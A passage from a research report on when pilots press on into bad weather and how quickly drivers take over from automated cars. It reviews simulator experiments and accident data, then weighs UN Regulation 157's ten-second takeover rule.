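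The experiment was also a mild test of risk-taking, because the pilots could legally continue under the general American minimums for visibility and ceiling. The programmed visibility never fell below 3 miles, and the lowest cloud base was 1,500 feet, over the last 10 miles before Gainesville. Ten minutes into each flight, Saxton simulated a radio failure so that the pilots couldn't ask air traffic control for permission to continue under instrument rules. In a real flight, a pilot with an instrument rating would usually try that first.

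Money had a similarly uncertain effect on the decision to take off. Knecht, Harris and Shappell, in *Effects of Visibility, Cloud Ceiling, and Financial Incentive on General Aviation*, asked 60 pilots to decide whether to depart in marginal weather. The effect of a financial incentive narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Neither visibility nor ceiling had a significant effect alone, but their combination did (p = 0.037), which fits the evidence that pilots weigh the two together. Their full report, *The Influence of Visibility, Cloud Ceiling, Financial Incentive, and Personality Factors* (2005), adds that none of ten personality tests, with more than 500 questions in total, predicted who would take off, so it would be hard to screen out risky pilots with such questionnaires.

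### Limits of the simulators

Pilots may continue into bad weather more readily in a simulator than in the air because a crash can't hurt them. But they also face less pressure to continue, since a volunteer who diverts doesn't have to pay for a hotel, explain the delay to passengers or collect the aircraft the next day. When Wiegmann and Goh asked pilots how much such pressures had mattered, they found no significant difference between those who continued and those who diverted, and they suspected that the pressures hadn't felt real. The 69% who continued in their experiment could therefore be higher or lower than the share who would continue on real flights. These experiments are more useful for comparing groups of pilots than for estimating how often pilots continue.

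Young trainees also made up much of the sample in two of the experiments. In Wiegmann and Goh's experiment, the median age was about 20, and half the pilots had logged fewer than about 80 hours under visual flight rules. Trainees may misjudge visibility because they have seen little bad weather. If so, misjudgement would matter less among experienced pilots.

Visibility on a screen may not look like visibility through a windscreen, and the direction of pilots' errors isn't consistent between simulators. Wiegmann and Goh found that pilots who continued overestimated visibility, but in a later cockpit simulation, general aviation pilots on average underestimated it over a range of conditions. The later result doesn't refute Wiegmann and Goh's comparison between the two groups, but it is evidence against the idea that pilots generally see bad weather as better than it is.

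A better experiment would ask pilots to estimate visibility during the flight, before they decide whether to continue, and would pay them for accuracy. Pilots who reported visibility below the limit and still continued would clearly have done so because of motive rather than misjudgement. However, the question itself might prompt some pilots to turn back.

### Whether training and displays help

If pilots misjudge the weather, teaching them to judge it should help. Trainees who learned a "slant-range" rule of thumb for estimating visibility from the air made better estimates than either a group taught to use distances on a map or a group given no training. The study did not test what the pilots would do next.

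Thirty-six general aviation pilots flew a simulated route along an Alaskan fjord as visibility fell below the limits for visual flight. Some had taken a web-based course on recognising deteriorating weather, some had taken a course that combined web lessons with practice on a PC simulator, and the rest had taken neither. The pilots who took only the web course were better at judging visibility and avoiding instrument weather. Strangely, the course with extra practice didn't produce the best results. Each group had only about a dozen pilots, so the result needs repeating.

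Cockpit displays can inform pilots about the weather or mislead them. In one cockpit simulation, pilots whose display actively reminded them about the weather were more aware of it than pilots who got no reminders. In Coyne's experiment, some views came with a map showing the official weather report for a nearby airport, and he deliberately made some of the reports wrong. Pilots were more willing to classify the conditions as instrument conditions when the map showed worse weather than the view outside, and less willing when it showed better weather. An out-of-date report of better weather could therefore encourage a pilot to continue despite seeing poor conditions ahead.

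Parmar and Thomas tried giving people a numerical estimate of the risk instead of a radar image. Pilots commonly use radar images of rain to steer around storms, but they have to work out for themselves how the storms will move and how the risk builds up along the route. People are poor at estimating cumulative risk. For example, if each minute carries an independent 1% chance of meeting hazardous weather, the chance of meeting it at least once in 45 minutes is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. Real storm cells don't move independently, so the true figure has to come from a forecasting model.

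Their display showed the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. The researchers compared radar images alone with three versions of the display, whose accuracy ranged from that of current forecasts to a level that is probably unachievable in a cockpit. Participants relied on the probability and made better decisions with it. However, they were novices doing a simplified navigation task, with training and feedback on each trial, and they did not have to fly an aircraft.

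A display like this would mainly help pilots who misunderstand the risk, and only when the forecast covers the danger they face. Rain radar doesn't show fog or low cloud that produces no rain, so a pilot following a coast under a sinking cloud base might see a clear screen. A pilot who already knows the risk and accepts it has less use for the number. O'Hare and Smitheram's result suggests that this pilot could instead practise making the choice from the aircraft's present position, ignoring the time and money already spent.

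## Accident records and surveys of pilots who did not turn back

Accident records cover pilots who were in real danger, so they show what can happen when pilots fly on better than simulator experiments do. They are less useful for explaining why pilots fly on, because most of the pilots in these accidents died and flights that turn back safely seldom produce a report.

### How common and how deadly

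In an FAA study, *Understanding the Human Factors Associated With Visual Flight Rules Flight*, Detwiler, Holcomb and colleagues (2008) examined 19,137 US general aviation accidents from 1990 to 2004 that involved crew error. Flying under visual flight rules into instrument meteorological conditions (VFR into IMC) was a cause or contributing factor in 609 accidents (3.2%), but these accounted for 954 of the 7,165 deaths (13.3%). Four in five of the VFR into IMC accidents were fatal, compared with fewer than one in five of the others.

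Older official figures look similar. Batt and O'Hare (2005), in *General aviation pilot behaviours in the face of adverse weather*, cite 4% of accidents and 19% of deaths for the US from 1975 to 1986, and 6% and 23% for Canada over almost the same years.

These accidents now seem to be much less frequent. The 609 accidents average about 41 a year, whereas Ryan's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase* reports that the pilots' association AOPA counted ten in 2023, all fatal. AOPA may define the category more narrowly, so the size of the drop is uncertain. American general aviation has also become safer overall. GAJSC (2026), a safety committee of government and industry, reports that 2025 had the lowest fatal accident rate on record.

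### Why violations look thirty times as likely

Detwiler and colleagues studied which human errors distinguish VFR-into-IMC accidents from other accidents. They trained pilots to sort the official investigators' findings into categories. At least two pilots coded each accident and settled any disagreements. The categories included decision errors, perceptual errors and violations. A decision error is a deliberate plan that turns out to be wrong for the situation. A perceptual error is a misjudgement of something like height or distance when the senses provide little information. A violation is a departure from the rules.

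The odds of a decision error were 2.1 times as high in VFR into IMC accidents as in the other accidents. The odds were 3.2 times as high for a perceptual error and 30 times as high for a violation. Errors of basic flying skill were less common than in the other accidents, many of which happened during landing.

Most of the ratio of 30 follows from how the accidents are defined, so it is weak evidence that these pilots habitually broke rules. Every accident in the group involved flying into cloud under visual rules, which is itself against the rules. The coders classed that act as a violation in 458 of the 609 accidents and as a decision error in the other 151.

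The published percentages allow a rough correction. The 458 entries for flight into cloud made up 86% of all the violations in the group, which leaves about 75 others. Even if each of those came from a different accident, only 12% of the accidents would include another violation, compared with about 10% of other accidents. The odds ratio falls from 30 to 1.2 at most. The same correction leaves decision errors in between 20% and 33% of the accidents, compared with about 28% elsewhere, so that difference may disappear too. The correction is a little too strict, since it leaves in whatever error defined the other accidents, but it removes nearly all the evidence that the pilots were unusually prone to breaking rules.

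The split between violations and decision errors is also weak evidence of motive, because it mostly followed the investigators' choice of words. When they called the flight into cloud "inadvertent", the coders recorded a decision error in 135 of 137 cases. When they wrote "continued", the coders recorded a violation in 221 of 227. But a pilot who misjudges the visibility also continues, and after a fatal crash nobody can ask what the pilot saw. The investigators documented a weather briefing in 42% of the accidents, and in 57% they couldn't establish whether the pilot had received one.

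The ratio for perceptual errors is more informative, but it mainly concerns what happened after the pilots entered cloud, so it doesn't explain why they flew into it. More than three-quarters of these errors involved losing control of the aircraft. Without a visible horizon, a pilot can lose all sense of which way is up, and investigators cited this disorientation in about a fifth of the accidents. That helps explain why flying into cloud is so deadly.

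### Comparing what pilots did instead of how it ended

Most earlier studies compared pilots who had accidents with pilots who didn't. Batt and O'Hare argue that this puts many pilots in the wrong group because luck has so much influence on the outcome, and they illustrate this with two Australian flights.

On one flight, a pilot with three passengers continued towards hills covered in low cloud, turned back too late and entered the cloud. Air traffic control used radar to guide the aircraft clear, and it landed undamaged. On another flight, a pilot turned back when a cold front arrived early, chose a field, flew over it to check for obstacles and landed. The aircraft hit a drainage ditch hidden by long grass and overturned, and the pilot broke an arm. A study of accidents would count the second flight as a failure and omit the first, because only the second ended in an accident.

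Batt and O'Hare therefore grouped 491 reports from the Australian accident and incident database by what the pilot did about the weather. The average position in the last column comes from the 191 flights for which they could calculate it.

| What the pilot did | Reports | Aircraft damaged | Someone killed | Share of planned distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flew into cloud or other instrument conditions | 280 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 57.6% |
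| Made a precautionary landing away from an airfield | 60 | 28.8% | 0% | 63.8% |
| Avoided the weather, for example by turning back | 151 | 4.0% | 0% | 42.2% |

The 12.1% fatality rate is far below the four in five that Detwiler and colleagues found, because it includes incidents that ended safely. Of the Australian flights into cloud that ended in accidents, 76% were fatal. Even 12.1% is probably too high, since a pilot who flies into a cloud and out again safely has little reason to report it.

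The table also helps explain why pilots put off a precautionary landing. These landings damaged the aircraft more often than flying into cloud did, so a pilot who mainly worries about damage may prefer to continue. But none of the 60 landings was fatal, although with so few cases the true fatality rate could still be as high as 5%. Pilots who land in a field without damage may also not report it, which would make the landings look more hazardous than they are. Batt and O'Hare doubt this because three-quarters of the reported landings were not accidents, but that doesn't show how many landings went unreported.

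The three groups did not differ significantly in age, flying hours, type of licence, type of aircraft or length of planned flight. This is weak evidence that experience makes no difference, because the database recorded total flying hours for only 132 of the 491 pilots.

Pilots' responses did vary with how far through the flight they were. Weather avoidance was most common in the first fifth of the planned distance (31% of cases), and flight into cloud was most common in the last fifth (28%). Just over half of the precautionary landings came between 60% and 80% of the way, although that is only ten landings. Batt and O'Hare conclude that pilots increasingly press on as they near their goal, and that the halfway point is a psychological turning point, since it has no operational meaning.

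Past halfway, the destination is closer than the departure airport, so turning back takes longer than going on. Part of the gap between the pilots who turned back and those who flew on into cloud also comes from the way the distance is measured. If two pilots meet the same bad weather, and one turns round while the other flies on into cloud, the one who turns will appear earlier on the route. But the two groups' averages differ by about 60 km on a typical 400 km flight, or 18 minutes at 200 km/h. That seems too long for a single encounter with cloud, so the pilots probably did behave differently as well.

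It is harder to say whether sunk cost was the reason, as in the dispute over the simulator experiments, because a forecast is also older by the end of a flight and more likely to be wrong. Above all, the database can't show what share of pilots turned back at each stage, because most pilots who turned back and reported a safe arrival are missing from it. Several pilots who avoided the weather came to officials' attention only because they forgot to report their arrival, which set off a search.

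A single flight can involve many decisions. In one of the reports, the pilot changed route, landed to wait for better weather, set off again, turned back and finally landed as a precaution. The pilot said the flight could just as easily have ended in cloud.

### Pressure from employers and passengers

Accident investigators rarely cite pressure on the pilot, which appears in only about 4% of the VFR into IMC accidents in the data from Detwiler and colleagues. Pilots who survive to be interviewed mention it far more often. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking* (Harris, Fein and Machin, 2022) covers ten studies of pilots of small aircraft and helicopters. In one study, 16 of 24 pilots who described a difficult encounter with weather also described social pressure.

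Some pilots were under financial pressure because their employers paid them only for flights completed as scheduled, and one employer reminded a pilot that hundreds of others wanted the job. Other pressure was more subtle. A manager might suggest that the pilot take off and "go take a look", since leaving was legal. Once in the air, pilots tended to continue under the cloud a little further at a time, to a point where turning back may no longer be safe.

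Passengers could put pressure on pilots without saying anything. One pilot found it hard to disappoint four people who wanted to see a lake, and another tried to land in a storm to collect a customer who had a funeral to attend. Pilots also put pressure on themselves, for instance because they didn't want to spend the night on the floor of a shack.

Risks that pilots take repeatedly without harm can also start to seem normal. Harris and colleagues include a survey of 251 pilots in which those who had entered cloud deliberately had met similar conditions more often than those who had entered it by accident. The survey can't establish whether familiarity made these pilots bolder or bolder pilots meet more bad weather.

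The true importance of pressure is probably between the investigators' 4% and the interviewees' two-thirds. Investigators can cite pressure only if evidence of it survives the crash, while pilots explaining a bad decision may find it easier to blame a manager than themselves.

### Airline crews who don't go around

Airline pilots have more training, a colleague beside them and a written rule, but they too usually continue. An approach is "unstable" if the aircraft is outside set limits, for example on speed, engine power or flight path, when it reaches a certain height. Airlines require crews to go around if the approach is unstable. *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's go-around project, reports that crews continue 97% of unstable approaches. The Foundation considers continuing an unstable approach the leading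 cause of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. Excursions were the most common type of accident in the 16 years of data it analysed.

To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots online in 2012 and asked them to recall in detail their most recent unstable approach. Pilots who had both continued an unstable approach and gone around from one were randomly assigned to describe one or the other. In all, 57% described an approach they had continued.

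Pilots who had continued the approach remembered much less risk than those who had gone around. They felt less able to challenge the other pilot, worried more about losing face, expected less company support for a go-around and agreed less with the company's policy. Neither total flying hours nor fatigue made a difference.

Random assignment makes the two sets of memories more comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of hindsight. Nearly all the pilots who continued presumably landed safely, which gave them a reason to remember the risk as small. Wiegmann and Goh's simulator experiment had the same weakness.

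Crews break the rule 97% of the time, so it has failed, but the fault could lie with the crews or with the limits it sets. Smith and colleagues, writing for the project, focus on the crews and their companies. They argue that pilots stop noticing threats once ignoring the policy has become normal, and that each safe landing reinforces the habit.

The survey results fit the other explanation almost as well. If the limits are so strict that they flag many harmless approaches, pilots will learn to ignore them, as they would a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Suppose the limits flag 100 approaches and crews go around on three. If a looser limit flagged only the 20 most dangerous and crews obeyed it half the time, they would go around on ten. To choose between the two limits, an airline would need to know how often each kind of instability leads to an accident and whether crews would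 obey the looser limit.

Crews already seem to apply a looser rule of their own. They reported going around more often when the aircraft was too slow or off its path, or when they couldn't see enough of the runway. They reported continuing more often when they could see well and excess speed was the only problem. This rule is seriously flawed because an aircraft that lands too fast needs more runway to stop.

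### Limits set before take-off

An instrument approach has a decision altitude, but the en route part of a visual flight usually has no equivalent. In an AOPA analysis, 71% of fatal accidents involving flight under visual rules into instrument conditions (VFR into IMC) occurred en route.

The National EMS Pilots Association (NEMSPA), which represents US air-ambulance pilots, has tried to fill this gap with the "en-route decision point". NEMSPA's 2009 leaflet *3 Layers of Protection* gives sample limits for helicopters. A pilot who has slowed to 30 knots below cruising speed, or has descended to 300 feet above the ground by day or 500 feet at night, must land, turn away or switch to instrument flight.

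Pilots naturally slow down as visibility worsens, then descend to keep sight of the ground, and the limits make use of this. In AOPA's *Decision point*, NEMSPA's president admits that he can't tell three miles of visibility from four, but any pilot can read an airspeed indicator. Pilots can't rely on weather reports instead. NEMSPA's *NTSB Board Member Rosekind Learns About EDP* describes a demonstration flight that heavy rain cut short at 100 feet while a nearby airport was reporting six miles of visibility.

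Experienced pilots of light aircraft also use limits of this kind. *The Three-Cue Rule* (Wood, 2026) describes an Iowa State University study that identified the weather cues they watch for and the thresholds at which they act. The speed limit suits helicopters better than aeroplanes, though, because an aeroplane needs enough speed to stay in the air. A pilot who enters cloud at full speed and normal height wouldn't reach either limit in time.

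To reduce pressure on crews, the leaflet also tells managers not to display the number of completed flights in crew work areas, and tells crews not to let a patient's condition influence the decision to fly.

The evidence that the decision point prevents accidents is thin. NEMSPA's *Enroute Decision Point*, a fundraising brochure, includes enthusiastic comments from pilots but says the idea still needs scientific validation. It proposes a simulator trial in which some pilots would fly as usual in worsening weather while others applied the limits. In 2015, NEMSPA announced simulator tests that would also examine whether 30 knots is the right figure. The brochure suggests using recorded flight data to find flights that exceeded the limits, which would include many that ended safely and never reached an accident database.

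A plan to divert doesn't help if the pilots abandon it. AOPA's *Disciplinary action*, which relies on a preliminary official report, describes two friends who set off in separate aircraft from Louisiana to Clarksville, Arkansas, 170 miles to the north. The weather was marginal and neither pilot had an instrument rating. They agreed to divert to an airport at Magnolia, on the way, if the weather got too bad.

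Two pilots flew below 1,000 feet in poor visibility for 20 minutes and entered cloud before they reached Magnolia. They decided to keep going because they believed the weather would improve further north. The leading pilot later drifted off course and died when his aircraft hit a mountainside. The other received a low-height warning from a navigation app, climbed at full power and came out of the cloud 15 to 20 minutes later. Although both pilots made the same decision, a comparison of accidents with safe flights would put them in different groups.

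AOPA blames a lack of discipline, but the plan was also weak. It named an airport to divert to but didn't define how bad the weather had to be before diverting, and the pilots met cloud before they reached the airport. If they had agreed to turn back on descending below 1,000 feet, they would have reached that limit within the first 20 minutes, while they could still see the ground.

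## Experiments on drivers taking over from automation

The pilots in the accident records were already flying when the weather worsened. A driver may be reading a newspaper when the car signals for a takeover in fog, and then has to start driving in conditions the controller could not handle. Researchers have measured how long drivers take to do this, mostly since 2015 and mostly in simulators.

### From the alert to stable control

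Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the driver must notice the signal, work out what it means, choose a response, move hands and feet to the controls and then act.

Many researchers measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or moved the brake pedal by 10% of its travel. The driver may not have finished assessing the road by then. Suppose road works block the lane and a chime asks a driver who is using a phone to take over. The driver looks up, sees the cones, checks the mirror for a gap, puts the phone down and starts to steer. The driver may still be looking for the gap when the measurement ends, and needs more time after that to settle the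 car in its new lane.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) measured part of this delay. Thirty drivers watched videos on a tablet while a simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When the car asked them to take over, they took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button that switched the car to manual driving. They first used the pedals or steering wheel substantially an average of 3.89 seconds after that, and 21.2 seconds after in the slowest case. During that gap, the automation was off and drivers moved the controls only slightly or not at all. Timing only the button press would have captured less than half of the average seven-second total.

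The risk continues after the driver's first movement. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that recorded drivers' braking, accelerating and steering 60 times a second just after they took control, a period of higher risk. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* studies how long drivers need to stabilise the car. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a demanding task reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

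### What makes drivers slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The tasks varied widely. In one experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, while in another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds to take over.

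Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative because the other conditions stay the same. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
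| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers who have more time choose to respond more slowly, using the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Response times in emergencies are therefore a better estimate of how fast drivers can respond. Age had no clear effect, possibly because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

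Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to widen the spread between drivers. The correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82, and the drivers with the 60-second countdown had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The published averages are slightly too low because they leave out drivers who never responded.

### Requests without time pressure

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening, after either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). Drivers were slower and varied more when they had been reading. In *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017),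 the University of Southampton says designers should consider the whole range as well as the average.

The slowest driver could probably have responded much sooner in an emergency, but a request caused by degraded sensors may not seem like an emergency to the driver. If a car signals the driver to take over because its radar has failed on a clear, empty road, a driver who is reading may continue for a while before responding.

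Drivers also took over faster with experience in a study on real roads, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*. Its 20 participants drove a route through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area while a person secretly played the part of the automation, a technique called the "Wizard of Oz" method.

Many experiments on urgent takeovers give drivers seven seconds to take control. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* uses that figure but acknowledges that the best one is much debated and that earlier studies tested five to eight seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request comes seven seconds before a car travelling at 100 km/h would reach a collision ahead.

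If a driver is travelling at 100 km/h and is seven seconds from an obstacle, they have to start braking within about 4.2 seconds to stop in time, because stopping at 5 m/s² takes 77 metres. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' data would manage this, but many slower drivers would have to steer around the obstacle or hit it.

### When fog hides the road from the driver too

Peng and colleagues ran half their scenarios in clear weather and half in light fog with visibility of 140 metres. The car ahead was two, three or four seconds away and kept its speed, braked gently or braked harder. Each driver completed all 18 combinations, giving 540 takeovers. Visibility had no statistically significant effect on how long drivers took to press the button or how long they then took to make their first substantial input.

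This experiment is weak evidence that fog is harmless during a takeover. At 80 km/h, a car four seconds ahead is about 89 metres away, so the fog never hid it at the moment of the request. All the participants had also driven in fog before and had practised the takeover. The experiment tested whether fairly light fog slows people's responses, but not whether they can deal with something they can't yet see.

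The second, more serious problem is that drivers needed about seven seconds on average to make a substantial input, while at 80 km/h the car covers 140 metres in 6.3 seconds. If a stationary lorry had been just beyond the limit of visibility when the takeover request came, a typical driver in this experiment would have reached it at about the time they first touched the brake. With a seven-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the time-budget formula gives a top safe speed of about 58 km/h. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because drivers responded faster when the car ahead braked, but they still took almost six seconds in total when it braked hardest.

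A car that is going to hand control to its driver in fog should slow down before or during the takeover request, even if its sensors would let it go faster.

Peng and colleagues report that earlier experiments on takeovers in fog had conflicting results. Newer studies have done little to resolve this conflict. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, leaves rain, snow and fog to future research. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* suggests that darkness may lengthen takeovers. Glare is worth testing separately because low sun can blind the camera and the driver at the same time, leaving the driver unable to see anything for a few seconds.

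### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers in a simulator could be slower to take over because a crash can't hurt anyone, so they feel less need to hurry. But participants also know that the experiment is about takeovers, which probably makes them faster. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation switched on, so participants had no time to forget that one was coming, whereas an owner might use the automation for months before a sensor fails.

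*Your Interface, Your Control* expects real drivers to take over more slowly than its participants, because the participants could anticipate the takeover request. One of its experiments used longer periods of automated driving, but some participants could still predict roughly when the request would come.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cautions that people may underestimate speed in a simulator's virtual environment. This matters most in the later stages of a takeover, when the driver has to judge how hard to brake or turn. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may be better at showing which conditions delay a takeover than at measuring exactly how many seconds it takes. A rule that specifies a number of seconds therefore needs the evidence that simulators may be worse at providing.

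### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which a January 2023 amendment raised to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system must issue one in these situations:

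- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver didn't respond.
- On detecting an unplanned event, such as bad weather, road works or missing lane markings.
- Immediately on detecting a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.
- When the driver unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second or appears unavailable.

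The system must keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic requires it. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add a physical signal, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop in what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, which may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

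The system may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also threatens safe operation. A car that loses one camera would therefore normally continue for ten seconds on its remaining sensors.

During the manoeuvre, the car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and stops wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be in its own lane. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre so it can try to reach the hard shoulder. After the car stops, the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system. This rule settles, for cars, the question Torens and colleagues raised about reactivation in aircraft.

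### Whether ten seconds follows from the data

In practice, the driver has more than ten seconds, because they can still take over while the car is braking. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds, so the total is about 19 seconds. From 60 km/h, the total is about 14 seconds.

Whether ten seconds is enough also depends on what counts as a response. Under Regulation 157, a driver can end the request by holding the steering wheel and looking at the road or the mirrors. That response is closer to the button press in Peng and colleagues' experiment than to the first substantial input. The slowest button press took 5.55 seconds, so ten seconds looks generous by that measure.

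Ten seconds looks less generous if the driver has to be controlling the car by then. The table estimates how often drivers in that experiment took more than ten seconds from the request to their first substantial input. The estimates add the average button time of 3.12 seconds to the delay that followed, and assume that this delay has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of slow responses.

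| Car ahead | Average delay after the button | Standard deviation | Estimated share over 10 s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 5.29 s | 3.85 s | 23% |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 3.65 s | 1.94 s | 6% |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 2.73 s | 1.34 s | 1% |

Many of the slow drivers in the top row probably saw no reason to act. Ten seconds therefore seems enough for most drivers who are awake and can see a reason to hurry, but too short for a sizeable minority who can't see one.

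Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews that came to similar figures. One judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and the other judged ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues refuse to recommend a safe time, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and researchers can learn little about those drivers from averages. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 takes longer than ten seconds, a researcher would need about 3,000 independent takeovers, all within ten seconds. Peng and colleagues recorded 540 takeovers, which were not all independent because they came from only 30 people.

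Ten seconds is a reasonable compromise, but the data don't establish it as the right waiting time. No waiting time would suit every driver, so the rule's safety depends on what the car can do while it waits. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in ten seconds, but the regulation requires a sensor range of only 150 metres ahead at that speed. The car must therefore be able to handle hazards it hadn't detected when it asked the driver to take over. A system with one failed camera and a good radar may be able to do this. In dense fog that degrades every sensor, a longer wait keeps the car driving without reliable sensing for longer.

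Regulation 157 partly allows for this. The system must reduce its maximum speed when its detection range shrinks, so that it can always stop behind a stationary obstacle. But that speed suits the car's reaction time. At 80 km/h, the minimum range is 60 metres, which leaves about half a second before the car has to brake at 5 m/s². A driver who took over at that speed and could see only 60 metres ahead would have the same half-second. The regulation also requires that a transition demand not endanger anyone. A manufacturer could reasonably read this as requiring a lower speed before handover, but the regulation doesn't specify one.

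### The new UN regulations

The UN rules approved in June 2026, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and the still-pending Regulation No. 185, cover automated driving much more widely. The global regulation doesn't take effect by itself. According to the Federal Register, each country in the 1998 vehicle agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it into its own rules. In the US, the road safety agency NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

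The new rules call the safe stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 amendment to the draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes this state the fallback in one annex and sets a deceleration of 4 m/s², as in Regulation 157. But the overall approach is different. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This gives manufacturers more freedom to choose a waiting time that suits their vehicles, but regulators will have to judge whether the evidence for that time covers drivers who are slow to take over.

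In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments that would make the rules on takeovers firmer, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The system would have to cancel a handover and fall back to a safe stop if the user isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If there isn't enough time for a handover, it would have to go straight to the safe stop. It would also have to escalate its warnings, hand over control gradually, and take back full control if the user drove unsafely.

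These are still proposals. The last one is attractive because it covers the seconds after the driver first touches the controls, which takeover time does not include. But it works only if the automation can still recognise unsafe driving, so it would help a drowsy driver on a clear day more than one who takes over because the sensors have failed.

### Bainbridge's objection

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the human's remaining part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and handle them. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has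 gone wrong. Both problems get worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

Her argument applies most directly to driver assistance that requires constant supervision. A level 3 system lets drivers stop watching the road and is meant to alert them when they need to take over. This addresses the problem of attention but not the loss of skill. The experiments provide some support for her concern about skill, since drivers were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. If a good system requests a takeover only once a year, each one may resemble a first. However, an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot test long-term loss of skill, and most participants drove their own cars manually every day.

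The usual response is to use graded warnings and monitor the driver. Sounds and vibrations seem to get drivers' attention faster than a light on the dashboard. Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise, the system must warn the driver, and issue a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

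Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then receive a warning for 15 seconds and a takeover request for ten. The car might therefore not begin stopping until 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, and at 130 km/h it would travel about two kilometres in that time. This delay is acceptable while the automation works, and manufacturers may detect closed eyes much sooner. But if the sensors degrade in the first few seconds, the car may issue its takeover request to a sleeping driver whom it still classifies as available.

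Driver monitoring is also better at detecting an absent driver than a confused one. A driver absorbed in a film blinks and moves normally, and one who has just looked up may face the road without understanding it. The crew of Air France 447 were awake and at the controls when their autopilot disconnected, but they still lost control of the aircraft. Regular practice would address confusion more directly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers over designing more kinds of warning.

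Both remedies also depend on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over. In the meta-analysis, 486 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions in which the driver received a takeover request. If a camera freezes and the runtime monitor misses it, the car issues no request, and a driver who has stopped watching the road, as a level 3 system allows, may have no other warning.

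## Accident investigations of automated craft given wrong sensor data

Aircraft have crashed because their software acted on false sensor data. A lunar lander crashed because its software rejected a correct reading. Air France 447 crashed even though its software recognised the false data and handed control to the pilots. Investigators used recorded flight data to reconstruct the sensor readings and the software's responses in these accidents.

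| Accident | Sensor data | How the software treated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | False spikes from one of three units | Accepted some of the spikes | At least 119 people injured |
| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | False values from one sensor | Accepted them | 346 people killed in two crashes |
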